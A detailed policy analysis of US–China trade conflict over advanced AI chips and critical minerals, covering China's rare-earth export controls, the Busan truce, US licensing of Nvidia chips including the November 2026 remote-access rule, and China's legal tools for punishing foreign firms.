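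Chipmakers need rare earths mainly for their manufacturing machines. According to Geopolitechs, dysprosium keeps magnets working in the heat of lithography machines, and yttrium compounds line the chambers in which plasma etches circuits. A person familiar with ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, said the company was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and US governments.

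### The American rules they copied

Several of China's rules had American precedents. The US *de minimis* rule covers a foreign product if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, and China's 0.1 per cent threshold works the same way. The US foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with certain American technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts, and China made an equivalent claim over goods made with its refining technology. The 50 per cent ownership test resembled the affiliates rule that Washington had issued ten days earlier, and Geopolitechs found the chip thresholds almost identical to those BIS uses. The ban on unlicensed help from Chinese citizens followed an American rule that keeps US persons from supporting Chinese chipmakers.

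Notice 61 covered more destinations than the US rules it copied. BIS's strictest chip rules concern exports to China and a few other destinations, whereas a company covered by Notice 61 would have needed Beijing's permission to sell to almost anyone. China had already tried to control trade between foreign parties before Notice 61. Its December 2024 announcement restricted resale from third countries. After April 2025, according to South Korean press reports that Geopolitechs cites, Chinese officials also wrote to Korean manufacturers telling them not to sell equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to American military contractors. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* nevertheless calls Notice 61 the first use of extraterritorial jurisdiction, a claim to govern dealings between foreign parties, in China's export controls.

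China has less power to enforce such claims. In *EMERGENCY POD*, Schneider and Ottinger (2025) interviewed Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls at the National Security Council under Biden, and Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*. McGuire pointed out that China can't easily see who resells rare earths outside its borders. It could hardly send inspectors to TSMC in Taiwan, and a threat to refuse TSMC's chips would be empty because China needs them. Miller thought chipmakers could draw on stocks or buy discreetly because they use such small quantities. He was more worried about carmakers, who need far more magnets.

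### What the controls did to supplies, prices and factories

The controls worked because China dominates refining and magnet-making more than it dominates mining. In 2024 it mined about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined about 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the strongest permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). Two decades earlier it had made about half of those magnets.

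RSIS reports that after China introduced licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, its rare-earth exports rose by 4.8 per cent year on year in April, fell by 5.7 per cent in May and rose by 60.3 per cent in June. Growth stayed above 20 per cent in July and August. These figures appear to cover all rare earths, including those that needed no licence, which would hide a steeper fall in the seven that did. The IEA describes exports as dropping sharply in both April and May. Part of the fall came from exporters learning a new procedure. RSIS argues that officials also sped up or slowed down approvals, citing the recovery in exports after the London talks.

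The IEA reports that many carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to get magnets, and that some ran factories below capacity or temporarily shut them. None of the published accounts gives the total output lost. The IEA estimates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car, so price alone doesn't explain the stoppages, but carmakers cannot finish a car if they cannot get the magnets.

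Prices outside China stayed high after shipments recovered. European buyers paid up to six times the Chinese price for some of the controlled rare earths in 2025. In its July 2026 outlook for critical minerals, the IEA put European prices for gallium, dysprosium and terbium at about five times Chinese prices, and for germanium at almost three times. The 2023 and 2024 controls therefore also had a lasting cost, though they closed no car factories. The price of tungsten, which China restricted in February 2025, rose sixfold, but the IEA attributes the price rises in such minerals to strong demand as well as export controls.

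Beijing suspended the October rules before their claim over foreign-made goods took effect, so the damage they would have done can only be estimated. The IEA calculates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of all the goods that depend on these materials, and the likely loss is much smaller because some firms would have stocks, substitutes or licences. MOFCOM said its own assessment had found that the effects would be "very limited" and that it would approve civilian applications that met the rules. Foreign firms had little reason to rely on that, given MOFCOM's record in April, when the controls were also a licensing system with no formal ban.

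### The Busan bargain

Trump responded to China's October package the next day by announcing an additional 100 per cent tariff on China and limits on exports of American software. McGuire recommended a response closer in kind, a licence requirement for 14-nanometre chips sold to China, starting on the day the Chinese rules were due to take effect. He expected both sides to withdraw their measures before then. Miller doubted that Beijing would believe the threat, because carrying it out would disrupt the supply of smartphones and many other goods.

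Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes from the American side. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, along with its measures against Chinese shipping. It cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl by ten percentage points, kept its highest "reciprocal" tariffs on hold and continued to charge the 10 per cent rate.

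China agreed to suspend the October mineral rules for all countries, along with the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since 4 March. It also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, curb exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. The law firm Pillsbury reported that MOFCOM then suspended the six October announcements until 10 November 2026 and the US-specific ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. China has since extended both suspensions into January 2027.

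Both governments kept their older controls. The White House listed no change to the performance limits on chips for China. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) emphasises that Beijing kept its April 2025 licensing requirement for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium that strong magnets need. Beijing also kept its ban on supplying the US military, which matters more to arms manufacturers than any of the suspended rules.

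Washington imposed new chip controls in October 2023 and December 2024 even though China had already retaliated with mineral export controls. After China issued new mineral rules in October 2025, Washington backed down within a month. The main difference was that American officials had since seen car factories run short of magnets. Miller recalled how sensitive the White House had been to that disruption, and the new rules threatened to repeat it on a larger scale. In the earlier model's terms, the expected damage from retaliation, *R*, had risen sharply. The minerals may not account for the whole change, because a different president was also in office, one more willing to trade security measures for commercial gains. Washington also gave up only a recent extension of its controls, which was much easier to concede than the chip limits themselves.

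### Whether the minerals flowed as promised

The White House said that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and that this amounted to removing its controls in practice. MOFCOM's statement on the deal did not mention such licences. Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals?* explains that, under Chinese law, a general licence lets an exporter with a record of compliance and stable customers ship repeatedly to named users without seeking approval each time. It lasts up to three years, instead of the previous six months. The state still chooses who qualifies and can keep checking where the goods go. On this reading, China agreed to simplify licensing but kept the power to refuse.

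The list of controls that the White House claimed to have removed varied. The Japan Times (2025) quoted the fact sheet as naming the controls of April 2025 and October 2022, but a later copy refers to all controls since 2023. The United States imposed its chip controls in October 2022, and Combs's timeline contains no Chinese mineral control that early.

China acted on part of the promise. RSIS reports that China issued its first batch of streamlined rare-earth licences to Ford in December 2025. But the fact sheet set a quantity for soybeans and not for minerals, so there was no agreed number for judging Chinese compliance. The high European prices suggest that supply outside China was still tight in spring 2026, but they are weak evidence of a broken promise, because the licences were for American users and their suppliers, and demand was also rising.

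In November 2026 Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, still described the arrangement as a suspension of restrictions aimed at the United States. She told VOA that general licensing and the military ban remained (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Chinese officials can therefore cut off a company's supply without any public announcement, by delaying its licence and blaming procedure. That makes a breach of the truce hard for Washington to prove, much as it would be hard to prove that a state ordered tampering with a chip.

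### How long the lever will last

Camba expects chip controls to outlast China's control of minerals, based on a comparison of their durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability. He argues that buyers adapt quickly, noting that Europe replaced most of its Russian energy imports in under two years and that Canada is backing a plant in Ontario to refine samarium and gadolinium, two of the metals China restricted in April. He also thinks refining will become more expensive in China as the government makes companies clean up decades of acid and waste, which would narrow the price gap with Western plants.

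Camba's argument that mineral controls are blunt is less convincing. He reasons that a full ban would also hurt Chinese manufacturers, while American rules single out particular chips. But China has not banned all rare earth exports. It has sorted customers by use and owner, refused military buyers and sped up licences when talks went well. Combs, writing before the October package, thought minerals were attractive to Beijing because restricting them did comparatively little harm at home.

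The main evidence against Camba's view is that new plants are slow to appear. New mines take most of a decade, and the IEA found that in 2025 only Malaysia, the United States and Estonia had industrial-scale refineries outside China. Many ores also contain uranium or thorium, which few countries can handle safely. Building a mineral refinery outside the dominant producer costs at least 20 per cent more, and sometimes over 150 per cent more, while running one costs about 50 per cent more. One process that improves magnets has only one equipment supplier outside China, which reportedly charges more than ten times as much. The October controls on refining equipment would have made these obstacles worse.

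Existing and announced refineries outside China could process only about two-thirds of the rare earths that the IEA expects non-Chinese mines to produce by 2035, and planned magnet factories could use only a third. Companies outside China would therefore still have to send some of their ore, and more of their refined metal, to China. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, but they have paid out much less.

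McGuire was more optimistic. He thought a serious political effort could bring substantial production online in one to two years, for less than the United States spent on its CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises domestic chip factories. Miller expected rare earths to be a chokepoint only in the short run, since a refinery is easier to copy than ASML's most advanced machines. The IEA's estimate supports them on cost. It estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, or roughly $6 billion a year. That is about a thousandth of the value of the annual production it considers at risk.

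A year and a half after the April controls, new American projects and higher Malaysian output have only slightly reduced the concentration of rare-earth refining, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. The IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China's share at more than 90 per cent of refining and almost 95 per cent of magnets. This slow progress doesn't prove McGuire wrong, because his timetable depended on a political effort that has so far been mostly promises. But an American government deciding on a penalty in 2027 would have to rely on existing refining capacity, most of which is in China.

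China can also influence how quickly its advantage erodes. RSIS argues that Beijing uses the controls cautiously because overuse would push other countries to find other suppliers, and that easing them during talks makes new refineries less urgent and less profitable. The rules remain written during each suspension, so China can readily resume them. Like American officials with chips, Chinese officials must choose between using their leverage and preserving it, and they have lost little by showing restraint since Busan.

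China's leverage extends beyond rare earths. The number of mineral products under Chinese export control has tripled since 2023, and the IEA found in 2025 that China was the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. Other countries could replace Chinese supplies of some of these minerals faster than those of rare earths, because the markets are so small that a few good projects could meet much of their need. But companies would need separate projects for each mineral, including gallium, germanium and tungsten, and Beijing could restrict any mineral for which those projects did not yet exist.

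## US chip controls during the trade truce, 2025–2026

Washington loosened its chip controls three times between July 2025 and January 2026, then tightened them in November 2026, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. China could have cut mineral supplies again at any time in that period. The American decisions therefore give some idea of how much the risk of another cutoff held officials back, though officials were also considering companies, revenue and summits.

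### The H20 and the Affiliates Rule

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July, a few weeks after the London talks, Washington let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue, but it did not change the limits on stronger chips. At the end of that month Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an early sign that Beijing might not want the chip.

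BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that can receive controlled American goods only with a licence. Before the Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025, a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary, because BIS treated the subsidiary as a separate firm. The rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed firms together owned at least 50 per cent. If one listed firm owned 30 per cent of a distributor and another owned 25 per cent, American exporters needed a licence to supply that distributor.

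The rule was in force for six weeks before Washington suspended it under the Busan deal. According to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), BIS has since moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, the day the truce expires.

Suspending the rule did not give Chinese firms a new way to buy advanced AI chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May 2026, after exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. The suspension mainly helped listed firms that wanted less sensitive American goods, so Washington could suspend the rule without weakening its chip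 policy much.

### Case-by-case review for the H200

The third loosening went further because it covered a chip that Washington had previously kept out of China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse a licence, but it now considers each application on its merits.

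The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a BIS measure that rises with both the number of operations a chip performs each second and the precision of those operations. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from China.

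An exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep banned firms from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users linked to eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. Before export, an independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance, but this can't reveal what a buyer later does to a chip.

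The testing requirement also lets the government collect a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country first. Washington then charges 25 per cent on them, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

Companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast released the licensing documents, which cover applications from December 2025 to May 2026, on 19 November 2026.

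The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military backing, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Commerce replied that the January policy had added significant security requirements. The committee also alleged that Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to handle some sales.

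### Chips approved in Washington and held in Hong Kong

Far fewer chips reached Chinese buyers than BIS had approved. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Many of the orders in the released documents are still marked "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

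Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and its forecast included no further sales, but she gave no reason.

Beijing had been restricting the imports for months. Republic World carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if Nvidia had sent the chips there under licence, only Beijing was keeping them out of the mainland. The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a fraction of what an H200 costs. Either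 Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the reported stock is too high.

Beijing aimed to make Chinese companies buy domestic chips, according to an article in the Hindustan Times. Huawei took about a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, roughly double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects domestic firms to supply nearly 90 per cent of that market in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Reaching that share will be difficult, because the chipmaker Huawei relies on can't yet make the most advanced chips, and high-end chipmaking tools are hard to get.

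A threat to stop selling H200s would therefore do little to deter Beijing from tampering with the few it admits, because it already turns most of them away. Chinese companies wanted far more chips than their government let in. A penalty would have more effect if it covered goods that both the government and the companies want, such as Blackwell chips or rented computing.

### An unwritten bargain over new restrictions

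American restraint went beyond the suspensions and licences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China let critical minerals flow to the United States. Bloomberg does not attribute this account to any official, and the White House's list of the Busan terms contains no such promise. MOFCOM later complained that a new chip rule broke an understanding between the two leaders, which suggests that Beijing believed there was one.

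Outsiders would have trouble counting any measures that officials shelved to honour the bargain, for the same reason that they could not count unpunished tampering. The measures that BIS did issue give some evidence of how officials approached the truce. BIS presented its May 2026 guidance as a clarification of an existing requirement and told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics noticed a similar approach in November, when Washington described its new rule as closing loopholes. That wording would make sense if officials wanted to tighten controls without appearing to break a promise.

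By then, both governments had grievances about the bargain. American officials complained repeatedly that Chinese magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller volumes than they expected. Bessent and Greer raised this with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in a video call in early November 2026.

China also retaliated during the truce, but not over chips. On 5 August 2026 MOFCOM barred Chinese organisations from doing business with seven American companies and organisations, tightened controls on drones bound for the United States and forbade Chinese firms to cooperate with American compliance and certification bodies. According to *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026), MOFCOM acted against six of the seven over American sanctions related to Xinjiang. The seventh, an Arizona company called Compliance Testing, had assisted Federal Communications Commission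 measures against Chinese products. The package came a month before Xi's expected visit to Washington. China kept its mineral export controls suspended, so it could evidently retaliate without restricting minerals.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November BIS released a rule restricting the Chinese AI industry's main legal means of using advanced American chips. Chinese companies could not import Blackwell processors, but they could rent computing time on them in other countries. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export because no chip was transferred. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

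The rule now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will give Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 570 chips at the January limit of 21,000 units each would reach this threshold. Data centres that share work count together. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents a Chinese firm more computing power than the threshold, the data centre needs a US licence.

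BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for certain preapproved buyers.

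Under the rule, Chinese companies can still rent computing power from data centres inside the United States and use foreign ones for some systems that recommend content to users. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so officials can ease the rule without withdrawing it. Even so, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Martin Lau, president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The largest companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have smaller reserves.

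Chinese officials had warned Washington against more limits on chip exports the week before, without effect. In the United States, Republicans had lost the midterm elections, members of Congress were pressing for action against smuggling, and Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, had just resigned from Nvidia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points to concern about diverted chips and predictions of intense congressional oversight. Officials must have started work on such a detailed rule before November, but that month's politics may explain its timing.

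The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as evidence that agencies were split over whether to issue it at all. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also negotiating with Beijing over magnets, so the department best placed to judge how China might retaliate was among those that wanted to go ahead.

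### China's response

MOFCOM expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" on 17 November and promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire as scheduled on 27 November.

On 24 November 2026, China extended its suspension of export controls on dual-use items. The extension runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027 and also covers superhard materials and stricter reviews of graphite exports, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen five days earlier, and the American rule was already in force.

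Chinese analysts described this as a postponement. In The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what to do, and that Beijing's response would depend on how much the measures hurt Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Xi also wanted calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

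Beijing gives up little by waiting. The US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so a threat to withhold it will be as credible in January as it was in November. The American rule has only begun to take effect, and data centres that were already renting to Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Several deadlines in both countries now fall within eight weeks of one another.

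| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2026 | China starts to require licences for exports of certain robots, parts and software |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce ends, as do the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule and China's suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls |
| 19 January 2027 | BIS stops taking public comments on the remote-access rule |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony ends |
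| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres above the threshold need a licence to keep serving Chinese customers |

The relationship has worsened since the extension. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a new tariff on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, set at 20 per cent for China. VOA reported that MOFCOM reserved the right to respond. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the overall rate would stay within the levels the two governments had agreed.

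On 30 November MOFCOM announced the robot controls listed in the table, citing national security. They cover walking and wheeled robots that weigh more than 65 kilograms without a battery, machines with certain speed, range or climbing abilities, the joints that move robotic arms and legs, and the software that trains and operates walking robots. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026), which summarises a report by Ars Technica, mentions two earlier American moves, the FCC's July ban on foreign humanoid and four-legged robots and Trump's October statement that imported industrial robots threatened national security. No account so far connects the controls with chips.

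China could still use the controls as leverage over chips. Morgan Stanley researchers estimated that the actuators for one humanoid robot cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers in 2025 and $58,000 from suppliers elsewhere. Refusing licences would quickly affect American robot makers, including Tesla, and licensing starts less than two weeks before the truce expires. But China had a separate quarrel with Washington over robots, and might well have imposed the controls without the November chip rule.

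Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). Officials had already claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained models on Blackwell chips, and the Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese models consistent with that claim. Because Hassett made action depend on confirmation, the administration can decide when the evidence is good enough.

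### Why Washington loosened its controls

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the strongest evidence that fear of mineral cuts led Washington to relax its controls. Washington suspended the rule within weeks of China's October controls, and the two governments have since extended their suspensions together. The release of the H20 is weaker evidence, because Washington also stood to gain revenue from it.

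The H200 decision is harder to explain as a response to pressure. China had suspended its October controls a month before Trump announced the sales, and it then kept most of the chips out, which would be odd if it had fought for the sales. However, Reuters describes the licensing as an arrangement negotiated by the two governments. Beijing may have valued the precedent of a looser limit, or a reserve of chips in Hong Kong that it could let in during a shortage.

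Company lobbying more easily explains the approval of H200 sales to China. Huang spent months arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia also had unusual access to the officials writing the conditions. Commerce shared its proposed conditions with the company, which collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Kessler also asked Teter to present the Chinese firms' views on a call with government agencies. It is not clear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits, so the testimony does not prove that Nvidia influenced the conditions.

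The remote-access rule appeared during the week in November when Huang was out of office. That week is a poor test of Nvidia's influence, because the election and the smuggling scandal came at the same time. Nvidia then brought Huang back at Trump's urging, but the rule stayed in force.

Revenue was probably a lesser motive. Applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's sales in the October quarter, the 25 per cent tariff would have raised about $600 million, a small sum for the federal government. Officials may have expected much more in December 2025, before Beijing limited imports. Revenue can't explain why they suspended the Affiliates Rule, because the suspension earned the Treasury nothing.

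Trump and Xi met three times in the first eleven months of 2026 and planned to meet again in December, so Washington almost always had a reason to delay chip rules for the sake of a successful summit. BIS still released the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting went ahead. A few days later a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, helping to meet a pledge from the leaders' May summit. Officials who had feared that a chip rule would wreck the diplomacy may be less worried about issuing the next one.

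The administration said that sales would keep China dependent. Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, the loosening was a strategy consistent with Fishman's account of how to deter a rival. Beijing's import limits undermine that strategy, because Washington can't make China dependent on chips that China won't let in. Rented computing was the form of dependence that Chinese developers had accepted, and it was growing when Washington restricted it, so the remote-access rule would have been a strange choice if dependence had been the main aim.

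Mineral pressure therefore seems to have worked best against restrictions that were new or still in preparation, while lobbying and the hope of making China dependent on US chips better explain the sale of stronger chips. A penalty for tampering would be a new restriction, the kind Beijing has resisted most successfully. The remote-access rule is the main exception, and its design may have helped. It applied to suppliers and data centres in many countries, named no Chinese official and contained no accusation against Beijing. A penalty that held the Chinese state responsible for tampering would have to include such an accusation, and Beijing would find it harder not to respond.

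## China's laws for punishing foreign firms

Beijing can also respond to an American penalty by punishing American companies, or foreign ones that helped Washington. Many of these companies have customers, suppliers or staff in China, and they cannot retaliate as a government can. Chinese officials once punished firms mostly through slow customs checks, sudden inspections and boycotts that they could deny ordering. Since 2020, China has adopted laws that let officials do so openly. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds that the latest two, from April 2026, mainly organise and extend powers China had been building since 2020.

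### Who decides, on what grounds and with what appeal

| Instrument | Who decides | Grounds | Penalties | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Several central departments, with an office at MOFCOM | Endangering China's interests; cutting off or discriminating against Chinese firms | Bans on trade, investment and entry; fines | Defence during an investigation; removal after correcting conduct |
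| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) and its 2025 rules | Departments of the State Council, China's cabinet | Taking part in foreign measures against Chinese citizens or firms; since 2025, other harm to China's interests | Visa refusals, frozen assets, bans on dealings | No appeal; since 2025, a request to the same department |
| Control list under the Export Control Law (2020) | MOFCOM | Breaking promises about a product's user or use; endangering national security; terrorism | No Chinese dual-use goods | Request to MOFCOM |
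| Decree 834 on supply chains (2026) | State Council and its departments | Discriminating against China or interrupting normal trade, with harm to its supply chains | Bans on trade, investment and dealings | None in the decree |
| Decree 835 on foreign jurisdiction (2026) | State Council departments | Promoting or carrying out foreign rules that China declares improper | Most of the penalties above, plus limits on data | Request to the same departments |

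MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) took effect on 19 September 2020, a day after Washington announced bans on the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. A firm under investigation may put its case, but officials can skip the investigation if they consider the facts clear. They may set a deadline for the firm to change its conduct. If it does so in time and repairs the damage, they must remove it from the list. Otherwise, they can choose whether to remove it. The provisions do not provide for appeal to a court.

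WilmerHale's *China's Unreliable Entities List* (2020) notes that China's Ministry of Commerce promised to list very few firms. The ministry named none until February 2023, when it listed Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary over arms sales to Taiwan. It added dozens in 2025.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 also applies to individuals. According to the translation in Registration China's *Anti–Foreign Sanctions Law of PRC*, officials may list anyone who directly or indirectly helped to draft, decide or carry out a discriminatory foreign measure. They may extend the penalties to that person's spouse and close relatives, or to a listed company's senior managers. Their decisions are final. The Unreliable Entity List lets a Chinese company apply for permission to keep trading with a listed firm, but the 2021 law has no such procedure.

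Officials at first used the law mainly in disputes over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet. The rules of March 2025 gave harm to China's security or development interests the same weight as interference in its internal affairs. *From Legislation to Action* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) connects this change with American export controls, tariffs and investment reviews. The rules also let officials freeze patents and other intellectual property, which could matter to a chip designer with few other assets in China. A firm under sanctions can now ask for relief, but it has to show how it has corrected its behaviour, and the department that punished it decides.

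The control list has a narrower penalty. The *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) lets MOFCOM list foreign importers and end users, who then cannot receive Chinese dual-use goods without special permission. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) also bars a listed firm's wholly owned subsidiaries in China from using general licences, so they must apply separately for each dual-use export. MOFCOM also has a milder watch list. Exporters to a watch-listed firm need individual licences, a risk assessment and a written promise about how the buyer will use the goods, and officials have no deadline for deciding on licence applications, according to CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* (2026).

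The State Council published Decree 834 on 7 April 2026. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun translates it in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026). Article 14 lets China answer discriminatory foreign restrictions with trade bans and special fees. Article 15 applies to foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese partners and cause or threaten substantial harm to China's supply chains. Zhong Lun warns that officials might apply it even to a company that moves a production line to South-East Asia. Under the commerce ministry's June 2026 rules for carrying out the decree, Chinese companies can request an investigation, so a customer that has lost its chip supply could seek one against the supplier.

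Decree 835 followed on 13 April. The State Council's legal department decides whether a foreign measure breaches international law, lacks a proper connection with the country imposing it or harms China's interests. It may then declare the measure improper, which bars anyone from carrying it out or helping to do so. The decree also has its own blacklist, separate from the 2020 list. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026) translates its name as "List of Unreliable Entities", while some law firms call it the Malicious Entity List.

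The decree could apply to chip controls. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, that China could use the decree against the effects abroad of export controls with *de minimis* thresholds. These controls cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts.

### A firm that must break one country's law

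Suppose a data-centre company in Singapore rents American chips to a Chinese AI developer and has a subsidiary in Shanghai. The customer wants more computing power than the November 2026 remote-access rule allows without a licence, and BIS refuses the licence. If the company supplies the customer anyway, it breaks American law. Fines can reach twice the value of each transaction, deliberate violators can go to prison, and BIS can block the company's future chip purchases.

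If the company refuses the customer, Chinese officials could treat the refusal as an interruption of normal transactions and investigate under Decree 834. The customer could sue in a Chinese court under the 2021 law, and also under Decree 835 if Beijing had declared the American rule improper. Only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption under Decree 835. The Shanghai subsidiary might qualify because it is registered in China, but its parent in Singapore apparently would not.

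Chinese courts and officials have enforced parts of this system. Zhong Lun describes a Nanjing case in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan, about $12 million, from a foreign partner that had stopped paying because of another country's sanctions. MOFCOM investigated the American clothing group PVH, owner of Calvin Klein, in September 2024 over its treatment of products linked to Xinjiang, and put it on the Unreliable Entity List in February 2025. American law bans most imports from Xinjiang because of forced labour.

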